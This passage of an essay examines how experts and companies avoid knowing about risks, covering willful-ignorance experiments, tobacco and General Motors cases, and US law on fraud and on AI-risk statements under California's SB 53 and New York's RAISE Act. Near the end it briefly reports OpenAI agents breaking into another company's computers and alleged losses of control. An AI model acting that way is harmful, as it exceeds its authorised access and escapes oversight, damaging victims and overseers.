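The commission was only 15 cents. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia also ran versions with payments 10 and 100 times as large, and found no significant change in the effect of the order. This is some evidence that the result holds at higher stakes, but only 110 advisers took part in the version with the largest payments, and their commission was still just $15.

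Higher stakes may not lead to more self-deception. When researchers reduced what advisers could gain from biased advice, only 13% asked to learn about the commission first, but raising the gain above its usual level did not increase the share in the same way. The researchers suggest that a bigger reward leaves people less torn about taking it. If that is right, someone with a fortune at stake may be more likely to lie outright than someone with a modest bonus, because she no longer needs to persuade herself first. Nobody has tested this with sums large enough to change a person's life.

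The experiments probably understate the problem in some respects. They show that people judge more fairly if they see the evidence before they know what they stand to gain, but most employees never get that chance. A toxicologist with share options knows before she opens the file that a reassuring result would benefit her, just like the adviser who learned about the commission first. She also has colleagues with the same options, while the people in these experiments mostly had to fool themselves alone. And she may be able to avoid the evidence altogether, as people in other experiments often choose to do.

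An hour in a laboratory is also too short to show whether a bias wears off. The Canadian records cover 14 years, and the advisers' expensive habits lasted throughout their careers. Linnainmaa and colleagues also cite a study of mid-level managers in securitised finance (the business of turning mortgages and other loans into bonds), who had more at stake. These managers put their own money into property during the mid-2000s boom, so they seem to have believed in the market their industry was helping to inflate.

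The own-money test is harder to apply to someone with a large holding in her own company, as with Holmes's unsold shares. Her shares are worth more if the public underestimates the danger, so she could keep them even if she thought the product was dangerous. Whether she uses the product herself or gives it to her children is better evidence of what she believes. If the product is addictive, though, her own use is as hard to interpret as Ronald Fisher's smoking.

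## Choosing not to know about a risk

People who lie or deceive themselves about a danger have usually seen some evidence of it. An expert with a financial stake can avoid having to do either by never looking for that evidence. In laboratory games, about 40% of people turn down free information about whether their choice will hurt someone else. Tobacco companies stopped research because their lawyers advised it. General Motors also failed for years to understand a deadly fault in its own cars, but mostly unintentionally. The legal doctrine of willful blindness covers some people who avoid learning the truth, but only if they already suspected it.

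### The experiment with a hidden payoff

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked people to choose between two payments. Option A gave the chooser $6 and a stranger $1, while option B gave each of them $5. When choosers could see all four figures, 74% gave up a dollar and picked B.

In another version, choosers knew that a coin toss had already decided which of two games they were playing. One was the game above, and in the other, the stranger got $5 from option A and $1 from option B, so A was better for both people. Choosers could see their own payments but had to click a button, for free, to see the stranger's. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% chose without clicking. Among people playing the first game, only 37% picked B.

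Someone who hasn't clicked has a decent argument for picking A. Both options give the stranger $3 on average, so taking the extra dollar seems to cost nobody anything. The harm comes from not clicking. Consider a chooser who would pick B if she knew that A hurt the stranger:

| | Her average payment | The stranger's average payment |
|---|---|---|
| She clicks | $5.50 | $5 |
| She doesn't click and picks A | $6 | $3 |

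She gains 50 cents by not knowing, and the stranger loses $2.

People may not have bothered to click. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested this with 54 students. Choosers had to open one of two folders, so staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. The researchers also could not tell who had chosen what. Still, 53% opened the folder that hid the stranger's payments, and the share picking B fell from 78% to 22%. The sample was tiny, but the result makes laziness a less likely explanation.

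### How many people choose ignorance, and why

*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of such experiments, which had 6,531 participants in all. It found that 40% of people avoided the information, and that the chance to avoid it reduced generous choices by 15.6 percentage points. Two of the researchers report in Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know* that 55% of people were generous when they had the facts, and 39% when they could avoid them. In the 14 studies for which Grossman and Hua found figures, between 16% and 73% of people stayed ignorant, and small changes in the design, such as which option was the default, made a large difference.

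Vu and colleagues think many people want an excuse to be selfish. Their best evidence is that people who chose to see the information were seven percentage points more likely to be generous than people who were given it without asking. This suggests some people are generous only when they cannot avoid the facts.

tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, object that anyone who doesn't look will probably take the larger payment, whatever their reason for not looking. They had several hundred people make similar choices over ten days. When people divided money between themselves and a charity, 22.5% stayed ignorant. But 20.4% also did so when dividing money between two charities, although they had nothing to gain. Even when the facts would have made one option plainly better, 13.5% did not look.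 Only about 21% of those who stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake behaved as an excuse-seeker should. These people looked at the facts in the other situations, and they were generous when nobody hid the facts from them.

The exact figure depends on how the researchers sorted people, but the objection is sound. Many people who fail to look are inattentive or dislike hard choices, so failing to look is weak evidence of a self-serving motive.

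Field evidence suggests that some people avoid facts that would change their behaviour. In *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, Epperson and Gerster studied meat-eating in a laboratory and in university canteens. People who preferred not to see free evidence about intensive farming responded particularly strongly when they did see it. The effect disappeared within two weeks.

### How tobacco lawyers stopped research

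A company has an extra reason to avoid learning about a risk, because people who sue it can obtain its research. A study showing that a product is dangerous then also shows that the company knew about the danger.

In 1968 Helmut Wakeham, the head of research at Philip Morris, wrote of a "gentleman's agreement" among cigarette makers not to do biological research on smoking in their own laboratories. He suspected that some of them were breaking it. R.J. Reynolds did have a biology laboratory, but in 1970 it closed the laboratory and dismissed the scientists, and company lawyers collected their notebooks. That year Wakeham recommended that Philip Morris buy a laboratory in Cologne, Germany, where it might do "things which we are reluctant to do in this country".

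By closing its laboratory, R.J. Reynolds gave up findings it might have made, so it knew less than it could have. Philip Morris still wanted the findings but preferred to keep them out of reach of American courts. This was concealment, since the scientists who received the results knew what they showed.

Philip Morris later closed a laboratory in the United States too. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble showed there that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, a standard sign that a drug may be addictive. Lawyers visited and examined the laboratory's records, and the company stopped him from publishing. In 1984 it shut the laboratory, and so avoided learning anything beyond what he had already found.

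In the mid-1980s J. Kendrick Wells, a lawyer at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, wrote that lawyers should be involved in every stage of the parent group's work on smoking and health. He wrote that scientists who believed smoking had been proved to cause disease were a difficult problem. If lawyers supervised research, a company could also argue that the results were covered by attorney-client privilege, which protects requests for legal advice. Judge Kessler found that the tobacco companies had misused this privilege to hide research.

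Any company that expects lawsuits will ask lawyers to review sensitive work, and outside scientists were already studying smoking. But the tobacco companies were warier of some results than others. In 1977 William Dunn, who ran behavioural research at Philip Morris, approved a study of whether nicotine caused withdrawal. He wrote that the company would pursue the subject vigorously if the study found no withdrawal, but that "we will want to bury it" if the results for nicotine resembled those for morphine.

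### The General Motors ignition switch

From 2002, General Motors (GM) fitted some of its small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a bump in the road could switch the engine off while the car was moving, which also disabled the power steering and the airbags. GM began recalling the cars only in February 2014. At the time it linked the fault to at least 13 deaths, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124.

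GM's board asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) described a company that had failed to understand its own cars. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that GM staff treated the switch as a matter of "customer satisfaction" for 11 years because they wrongly believed that drivers could still steer after the engine stalled. The safety team tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company car park, according to Insurance Journal (2014).

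The engineers found possible solutions and presented them in November 2004 to two committees, which did nothing. The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* quotes the Valukas report on the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan, then left the room and ignored it.

In 2006 Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, approved a stronger version but kept the old part number, so investigators who later wondered why newer cars had fewer problems thought the switches were identical. DeGiorgio has said he does not remember ordering the change. An engineer working for the family of a dead driver eventually discovered the change by comparing old and new switches, a test GM could have done at any time for almost nothing.

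GM also discouraged people from writing things down. Valukas found that some employees took no notes at critical safety meetings "because they believed GM lawyers did not want such notes taken" (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2014). A 2008 training presentation advised staff to write "issue" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". Lower-level lawyers approved a $5 million settlement with one victim, yet GM's top lawyer did not learn of the Cobalt lawsuits until January 2014.

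DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report* records that GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, stressed that the company's investigator, Anton Valukas, had found no conspiracy to cover up the facts and no evidence that employees had traded safety for cost. Fifteen people lost their jobs. But Valukas chaired a law firm that already worked for GM. In *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014), the Center for Auto Safety called his report a corporate defence and accused him of leaving out material showing that senior managers had regarded stalling as a safety defect.

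In a 2015 agreement with federal prosecutors, GM admitted that it had concealed the defect from regulators from the spring of 2012 until the recall about two years later, and it paid $900 million. Some GM staff knew by the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags, so those two years count as deception rather than ignorance.

### Four ways for a company to avoid knowing

| Method | Example | Who does not find out |
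|---|---|---|
| Not commissioning a test | The cigarette makers' agreement not to do biological research | Everyone, including the company |
| Splitting information between departments | Different GM staff dealt with stalling, airbag failures and lawsuits | Each department, although the company has all the pieces |
| Routing research through lawyers | Brown & Williamson's lawyers supervised scientific work | Courts and the public |
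| Discouraging written records | GM employees took no notes at safety meetings | Courts, regulators and staff who join later |

Using lawyers or taking no notes mostly hides what somebody inside the company already knows. An engineer who takes no notes at a safety meeting still hears what her colleagues say.

Splitting information between departments can leave everyone sincerely unworried. Suppose three departments each think there is a 5% chance that a part is deadly. Each then receives a separate report that multiplies the odds by four, which raises its estimate to 17%. A busy manager might postpone dealing with that. Someone who read all three independent reports would put the chance at 77%. A company can split information this way on purpose or by accident, and large companies usually need specialised departments anyway.

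### McGoey's account of ignorance as a resource

Linsey McGoey, a sociologist at the University of Essex, argues in *The Logic of Strategic Ignorance* (2012) that ignorance often helps powerful people and organisations obtain resources and deny liability after a disaster. Her main example is Ketek, an antibiotic that American regulators approved in 2004 and that doctors later linked to liver failure. One doctor had fabricated data in a large safety study of the drug. When the scandal broke, McGoey writes, the parties involved competed to show how little they had known.

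She also points out that experts who ought to know something are especially useful when they don't, because others can cite their ignorance as an excuse. A chief executive, for example, can tell critics that even the safety department saw no problem.

This helps explain why ignorance can last in a company without anyone planning it. Managers will learn to nod instead of asking awkward questions if asking brings them unwelcome duties and nodding does not. McGoey's account is less good at identifying when ignorance is accidental, since almost any ignorance benefits somebody for a while. GM's ignorance saved it the price of a recall in 2005 but later cost it billions of dollars, so even a purely selfish GM would have replaced the switch if it had been well informed.

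### The two-part test for willful blindness

The US Supreme Court set out its test for willful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, wanted to supply fryers to an American company. It bought a fryer made by the French firm SEB and copied everything but its appearance. The fryer had no American patent markings because Pentalpha had bought it in Hong Kong. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but did not tell him it had copied SEB's fryer. He did not find SEB's patent and reported no infringement.

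SEB had to prove that Pentalpha knew it was encouraging others to infringe a patent. The court held that willful blindness would be enough, as the full opinion reproduced by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, explains. The test has two parts:

1. The defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

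Pentalpha met both requirements. It had copied the fryer because it thought the technology was advanced and valuable, so it had good reason to expect that it was patented. The judges could think of no motive for not telling its lawyer about the copying except to create "plausible deniability". The lawyer fits McGoey's description of a useful expert.

The court rejected a lower court's looser test, "deliberate indifference to a known risk". Doing nothing about a risk may amount to recklessness, which is enough for some other legal claims, but it is not willful blindness.

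Justice Anthony Kennedy, the only dissenter, wrote, "Willful blindness is not knowledge." He reasoned that a person can think something highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He also thought that juries could often infer actual knowledge from the same evidence, and that it was not obvious whether avoiding the truth was as bad as knowing it. Most people seem to share that last doubt. *A framework for blaming willful ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) reviews studies in which people blamed the willfully ignorant less than those who knew, but more than those who were ignorant by accident.

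### Applying the test to tobacco and General Motors

The tobacco companies' conduct fits the test well. Dunn's memo shows that he thought a result like morphine's was a real possibility. The companies also acted deliberately when they closed laboratories and moved experiments abroad, and an executive who understood why they had done this could hardly claim to have suspected nothing. Prosecutors rarely needed the doctrine against the industry, though, because so many people in it knew about the risk.

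Most of the GM staff would pass as honest under the test. Engineers who thought a stalled car was merely annoying did not believe there was a high probability that it was deadly. The committees that ignored the proposed solutions were indifferent, but inaction is not a deliberate step to avoid a fact. People who refuse to take notes avoid creating a record, but they still learn the facts. If the Center for Auto Safety is right that senior managers considered stalling dangerous, those managers come closer to meeting the first part of the test, but someone would still have to show that they avoided finding out more. Prosecutors charged no individual at GM over the switch.

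### The person who never suspected

An expert who never suspects that a product is unsafe, because it is convenient to believe it is safe, meets neither part of the test. The expert in the earlier example believes that the risk of serious harm is 8%, although her files support 20% and an easily obtainable study would show 30%. She turns the study down because she sincerely thinks it would waste money. She does not believe that harm is highly probable, so she isn't willfully blind, however much her shares have influenced her judgment. The Model Penal Code, an influential guide to American criminal law, treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge of it, but makes an explicit exception for a person who "actually believes" that it does not exist.

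An unbiased expert might also escape liability. If she believed the risk of serious harm was 20%, she would still think the product was probably safe, even though that risk would alarm any customer. A prosecutor could argue that the relevant fact was that a serious risk existed, and that she was certain of it. But then she already knew the relevant fact, and the prosecutor would not need to show that she had avoided learning it.

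The doctrine therefore covers people who partly deceive themselves but not those who do so completely. The advisers who paid five cents to learn their commission before seeing the evidence had arranged to be biased, but many of them may have suspected nothing by the time they recommended a product. Pentalpha gave itself away by hiding the copying from its lawyer. An expert who suspects nothing has no reason to do that, so she also leaves less evidence.

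## What the law requires a company to have known or intended

An expert who sincerely believes her own reassurance is not willfully blind and has not committed fraud, but she or her employer can still be liable under other American laws. Some of these laws depend on how carefully she formed her belief, and others only on whether her statement misled people. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and governs the most powerful AI models, protects a statement about catastrophic risk only if it was both honest and reasonable.

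The expert from the earlier example, here called Anna, believes the risk of serious harm is 8% but tells the public it is 1%, although her company's files support 20%. Her colleague Beth believes the risk is 1% and says so. The table shows whether each has broken the law or exposed her company to liability, assuming the other requirements of a claim are met, such as a customer having lost money.

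| Law | State of mind required | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail and wire fraud (criminal) | Intent to defraud | Yes | No |
| Securities fraud | Intent or recklessness | Yes | Probably not |
| False Claims Act | Knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard | Yes | Probably not |
| Opinions in a share registration statement | None, for the company | Yes | Yes, if it left out the 20% evidence |
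| Negligent misrepresentation | Lack of reasonable care | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Bad faith or unreasonableness | Yes | Probably |
| Consumer protection law | Usually none | Yes | Yes |
| Failure to warn | None, if the danger was knowable | Yes | Yes |

Beth's belief is further from the evidence than Anna's, yet the law with the heaviest penalties treats her as innocent.

### Criminal fraud and honest belief

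Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant meant to deceive someone out of money or property. A sincere belief that the statement was true is a complete defence, even if the belief was unreasonable.

The US Supreme Court applied this idea broadly in a tax case, *Cheek v. United States* (1991). John Cheek, an airline pilot, had stopped filing returns because, he said, he believed wages were not income. The court held that a jury could not convict him if he really believed this, however unreasonable it was. But jurors could treat how unreasonable the belief was as evidence that he did not hold it, and a second jury convicted him. Jurors would have similar reason to doubt Beth's sincerity if prosecutors showed them the files.

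Judges often tell juries that an honest belief that the business would succeed and nobody would lose does not excuse a defendant who lied to get money. That is why Elizabeth Holmes's faith in her technology did not protect her from conviction.

Anna might also avoid conviction. A prosecutor would have to prove that she believed the figure was 8%, and she may never have written that down. And if she said 1% at a conference to win an argument about regulation, she was not trying to get her listeners' money or property, so she did not commit wire fraud.

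### Securities fraud and protected forecasts

Investors who sue for securities fraud must prove scienter. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that negligence is not enough. It left open whether recklessness is enough, but the federal appeals courts have held that it is. They usually define recklessness as an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger of misleading investors, where the speaker knew of the danger or it was so obvious that the speaker must have known. This standard gives Beth some protection, but less than criminal law does, because a judge may decide that nobody could have read those files and missed the danger.

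Under *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), investors' complaint must also set out facts that make scienter at least as plausible as any innocent explanation. They normally have to do this before discovery, so they need evidence of Anna's private 8% before they can get the documents that would reveal it. Leaks and former employees are therefore important sources in these cases.

Congress gave forecasts extra protection in 1995. To win a private suit over a forward-looking statement, investors must prove that the speaker actually knew it was false, and proof of recklessness is not enough. A company can also protect a forecast by attaching meaningful warnings, and some appeals courts have held that such warnings protect it even if the speaker did not believe it.

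The protection mainly covers financial projections, management's plans and the assumptions behind them, so an estimate of how dangerous a product is may not qualify. It does not apply to statements made in connection with a company's initial public offering, or to cases brought by the government's securities regulator.

### SuperValu and what the defendant thought at the time

The False Claims Act lets the government recover triple damages from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for its money. An AI company might break it by billing a government department for a system it had falsely certified as safe. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), whistleblowers said two pharmacy chains had reported their ordinary retail prices as their "usual and customary" prices, although many customers paid much less. A lower court had ruled for the chains because someone could reasonably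 have read the phrase to mean retail prices, even if the chains themselves had not.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that liability depends on what the defendant thought when it made the claim, not on whether its lawyers can later find a reasonable interpretation. Anna's company therefore could not excuse her by hiring a scientist to testify that 1% was a reasonable estimate.

The same reasoning helps Beth, who was not aware of any substantial risk that she was wrong. But the court expressly left open whether a person could be reckless under the Act by missing a risk so obvious that she should have seen it.

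### When a sincere opinion still misleads

A company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement, and if the statement is false or misleading, investors can sue without proving that the company intended to deceive them (scienter). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later sued it over payments from drug makers, and investors sued over what it had written about the contracts.

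In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But it added that investors expect an opinion to be not only sincere but also one that "fairly aligns with the information in the issuer's possession at the time". Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or after its lawyers have told it the opposite. Such an opinion can mislead investors by leaving out how the company reached it.

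Under this test, a registration statement that gave Beth's 1% and left out the evidence for 20% would probably be misleading. Nobody would have to show that Beth doubted her figure, because the test measures the bias gap directly by comparing her opinion with the files. The lawyer example suggests that the test can also cover part of the ignorance gap. If investors would assume that a company had run the obvious safety study before giving a figure, the company may have to disclose that it hadn't.

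Kagan also wrote that a company does not have to disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion, such as one junior lawyer's doubts. Courts have since applied *Omnicare* to ordinary securities fraud, where it is less useful against a sincere speaker because investors must still prove scienter.

### Claims that require no intent to deceive

California's civil code defines one kind of deceit as asserting something untrue as a fact with "no reasonable ground for believing it to be true". Lawyers call this negligent misrepresentation, and Beth could be liable for it. But the claimant must have relied on the statement and been harmed as a result, and courts often limit the claim to people the speaker meant to guide and to statements about the present. The claim may therefore not cover a remark to the general public about the next ten years.

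Consumer protection law avoids most of those limits. The Federal Trade Commission treats an advertisement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, whatever the advertiser intended. It also expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, which gives them a reason to do the study. California's unfair competition law also requires no intent. The state can collect up to $2,500 per violation, and in 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

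These laws mainly cover speech that helps to sell something, because the US Constitution gives other speech more protection, but the boundary is disputed. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court allowed a suit over letters and press releases in which Nike defended conditions in its suppliers' factories, even though the statements were part of a public debate. In *ONY v. Cornerstone* (2013), a federal appeals court in New York refused to treat a scientific article's contested conclusions as false advertising when nobody had shown that the data were fabricated. So Beth would be much safer giving her 1% in a journal than in a brochure.

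Public nuisance law concerns interference with the health, safety or comfort of the public, and a state can use it to make a company pay to remove a hazard. It doesn't require an intent to deceive, but it may require that the company knew of the hazard. When California counties and cities sued former makers of lead paint, a state appeals court ruled in 2017 that the companies were liable only if they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Courts in other states have been less receptive to nuisance claims, and Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment over opioids in 2021.

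A manufacturer may also be liable for failing to warn. In an asbestos case, *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. California's courts ask whether the danger was known or knowable from the best science available when the product was sold. Of the rules in this section, only this one directly addresses the ignorance gap, because a company gains no defense by skipping an easy study. The rule covers only products, and courts are still deciding when software counts as one. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot go ahead.

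Some laws punish executives who neither made a false statement nor knew of a violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, over a rat infestation in a Baltimore warehouse. Park had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had not done so. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to do either. He was fined $250, but two egg company executives later received three months in prison under the same doctrine. Three Purdue executives also pleaded guilty under it in 2007. The doctrine applies mainly in food and drug law, and AI executives face no equivalent.

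### How a company can know something

A company is normally responsible for what its employees do at work for its benefit. Deciding what the company knew is harder when no single employee knew everything. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash 31 times, each time using several smaller cheques at once, and the bank did not file the reports that federal law required. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. An appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that large companies divide up their work and should not be able to plead ignorance as a result.

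The collective knowledge doctrine treats a company as knowing everything its employees know between them. Critics object that this can make a company guilty when no individual in it is. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in a 1997 law review article that the decisions usually cited for the doctrine did not support it. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington overturned a False Claims Act verdict because the judge had let the jury combine what different employees knew. In securities cases, most courts look for an individual who made or approved the statement and had the required state of mind, much as Judge Kessler did with the tobacco executives.

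Judge Richard Posner suggested a compromise in 2008. If General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none, a court could infer fraud without identifying the culprit, because someone senior enough to know the announcement was false must have approved it.

The critics seem right about intent, and the appeals judges in the tobacco case also doubted that intent could be collective. Their case is weaker for knowledge, especially when a company has deliberately kept its scientists' findings from the people who write its press releases. The problem mostly disappears under laws that depend on reasonableness, because a judge can compare the press release with the company's files without asking who had read the files.

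### California's rule on statements about catastrophic risk

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* bars them from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. These bans don't apply to a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the ...".

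The word "and" means that a statement must meet both conditions. Anna's fails the good faith condition because she did not believe it. Beth's meets that condition but probably fails the other, because her company's files supported a figure twenty times as high. If legislators had written "or", Beth's sincerity would have protected her company however biased she was. Because the law requires more than sincerity, it is closer to a negligence rule than to a fraud rule.

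Courts will find it easier to judge whether a company's claims about test results or safeguards are reasonable than whether its estimates of catastrophic risk are. If a company says that a model gave no useful help with biological weapons, but its own evaluators recorded that it did, a judge can see the problem without a theory of AI risk. Informed people disagree enormously about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, so a court would struggle to call an estimate of 1% unreasonable if respected scientists outside the company also defended it. A bias that the whole industry shares could pass as reasonable for the same reason. The statute also does not specify whether a reasonable speaker must look for evidence she lacks, so it is unclear whether it covers the ignorance gap.

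The rule covers exaggeration as well as reassurance. A company could also break it by overstating the danger of its models to make them sound powerful or to get rivals regulated.

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* gives a narrow definition of catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. False claims about jobs or about a chatbot's safety for teenagers fall outside this definition. Because the risk must be foreseeable, a company could also argue that it could not have misdescribed a risk nobody could foresee.

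California Legislature's *California § 22757.15* (2025) sets a modest maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company liable to pay it. Only the attorney general can sue, and only large frontier developers pay. Smaller frontier developers must obey the rule on catastrophic risk, but the section sets no penalty for them, or for the executive or researcher who made the statement. A California State Assembly analysis from September 2025 shows that late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the exception for honest and reasonable statements.

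A rule that punishes bad statements gives companies a reason to say less. Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* disagreed about how much this matters. One said companies already had reasons to avoid the subject, and another said the penalty does more good than harm if the law also forces companies to say enough. SB 53 does require large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They may redact trade secrets and sensitive details, but must keep the full versions for five years. An investigator could later use those copies to learn what the company knew when it published the summary.

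### New York's RAISE Act and the federal proposals

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's rule on statements, both the prohibition and the exception, almost word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The maximum penalty for a first violation is the same as California's, but it rises to $3 million for later ones. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

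An earlier version of New York's act barred developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements in the documents the law required, according to National Law Review. That wording would have protected sincere speakers, including Beth's company. The amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 made the rule stricter by removing "knowingly" and extending it beyond the required documents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments were meant to align the act with California's.

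The act's penalty section covers large developers that break any part of the rule on statements, including the part on catastrophic risk. The law firm Davis Polk has written that the act provides no enforcement against misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this seems to be right only for smaller developers.

Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but Congress might override all three state laws. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that he considers too burdensome. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would make large developers disclose catastrophic risks and would stop states for three years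 from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Companies would probably argue that the bill blocked SB 53, and states would reply that SB 53's ban on misleading statements does not target development. In early December 2026 the federal standard was still only a possibility, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026).

### Enforcement so far

Nobody appears to have enforced SB 53's rule on statements yet. The nearest thing to a test is a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the group's allegation that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including on loss of control, but didn't. If this is true, OpenAI's good faith may not matter. The good-faith exception covers only false or misleading statements, so a company can't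 use it to excuse failing to publish a required document or to follow its own framework.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). California's attorney general still sued OpenAI that November, alleging among other things that it had misled the public about its safeguards. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the unfair competition law and the public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of acting knowingly, but under the unfair competition law the state can win on misleading statements without proving that OpenAI acted knowingly.

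Four nonprofit groups also sued under the unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants. The groups want court orders rather than damages. Unlike the attorney general, private parties who sue under this law must show that they lost money or property. They may find this harder to prove than the companies' state of mind.

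New York is preparing to enforce its law from the start. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit on 17 November and had begun hiring for it.

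## What lawsuits and leaks show about AI companies' private views of risk

Outsiders have seen only a small part of the AI companies' internal papers, mostly from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The best-known exhibits and leaks do not show executives privately rating the danger of AI much higher than they do in public. Where private and public statements conflict, they are usually about money, openness or control of the company. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, California alleges that OpenAI promised careful testing and did not deliver it. This is the most serious claim about safety, and it is still unproven.

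Documents written at the time are the best evidence, because nobody can change them later to suit a lawsuit. Testimony relies on memory, though witnesses give it under oath. An allegation in a complaint is only a claim that one side hopes to prove.

| Record | Private | Public | Conflict? | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman's email to Elon Musk, May 2015 | Nobody can stop AI, so someone other than Google should build it first | AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | No | Document |
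| Ilya Sutskever's email to Musk, January 2016 | OpenAI should share less as it gets closer to building AI | OpenAI will encourage its researchers to publish | Yes, about openness | Document |
| Greg Brockman's journal, 2017 | Doubts about staying a non-profit | OpenAI is a non-profit working for humanity | Yes, about money | Document |
| Mira Murati's deposition, 2026 | Altman wrongly told her that a model could skip a safety review | Nothing comparable | Unclear | Testimony |
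| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Leavers who criticise the company may lose their shares | Altman says he did not know about this | Partly | Leaked documents |
| Florida's complaint, June 2026 | Staff warnings that OpenAI suppressed | Reassurances about ChatGPT | Yes, if true | Allegation |
| California's complaint, November 2026 | More than 80 losses of control | Far fewer disclosed, and promises of strict oversight | Yes, if true | Allegation |
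| Letter from three dismissed researchers, October 2026 | Models are getting harder to monitor | OpenAI's chief scientist agrees | Not about risk | Signed statement |

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a charity in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. In 2024 he sued Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, accusing them of turning the charity into a business to enrich themselves. After a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims.

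OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts". This goes well beyond what the jury decided. The jurors rejected Musk's argument about when the alleged betrayal happened or when he learned of it, but they did not decide whether anyone had betrayed the charity. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, plans to appeal.

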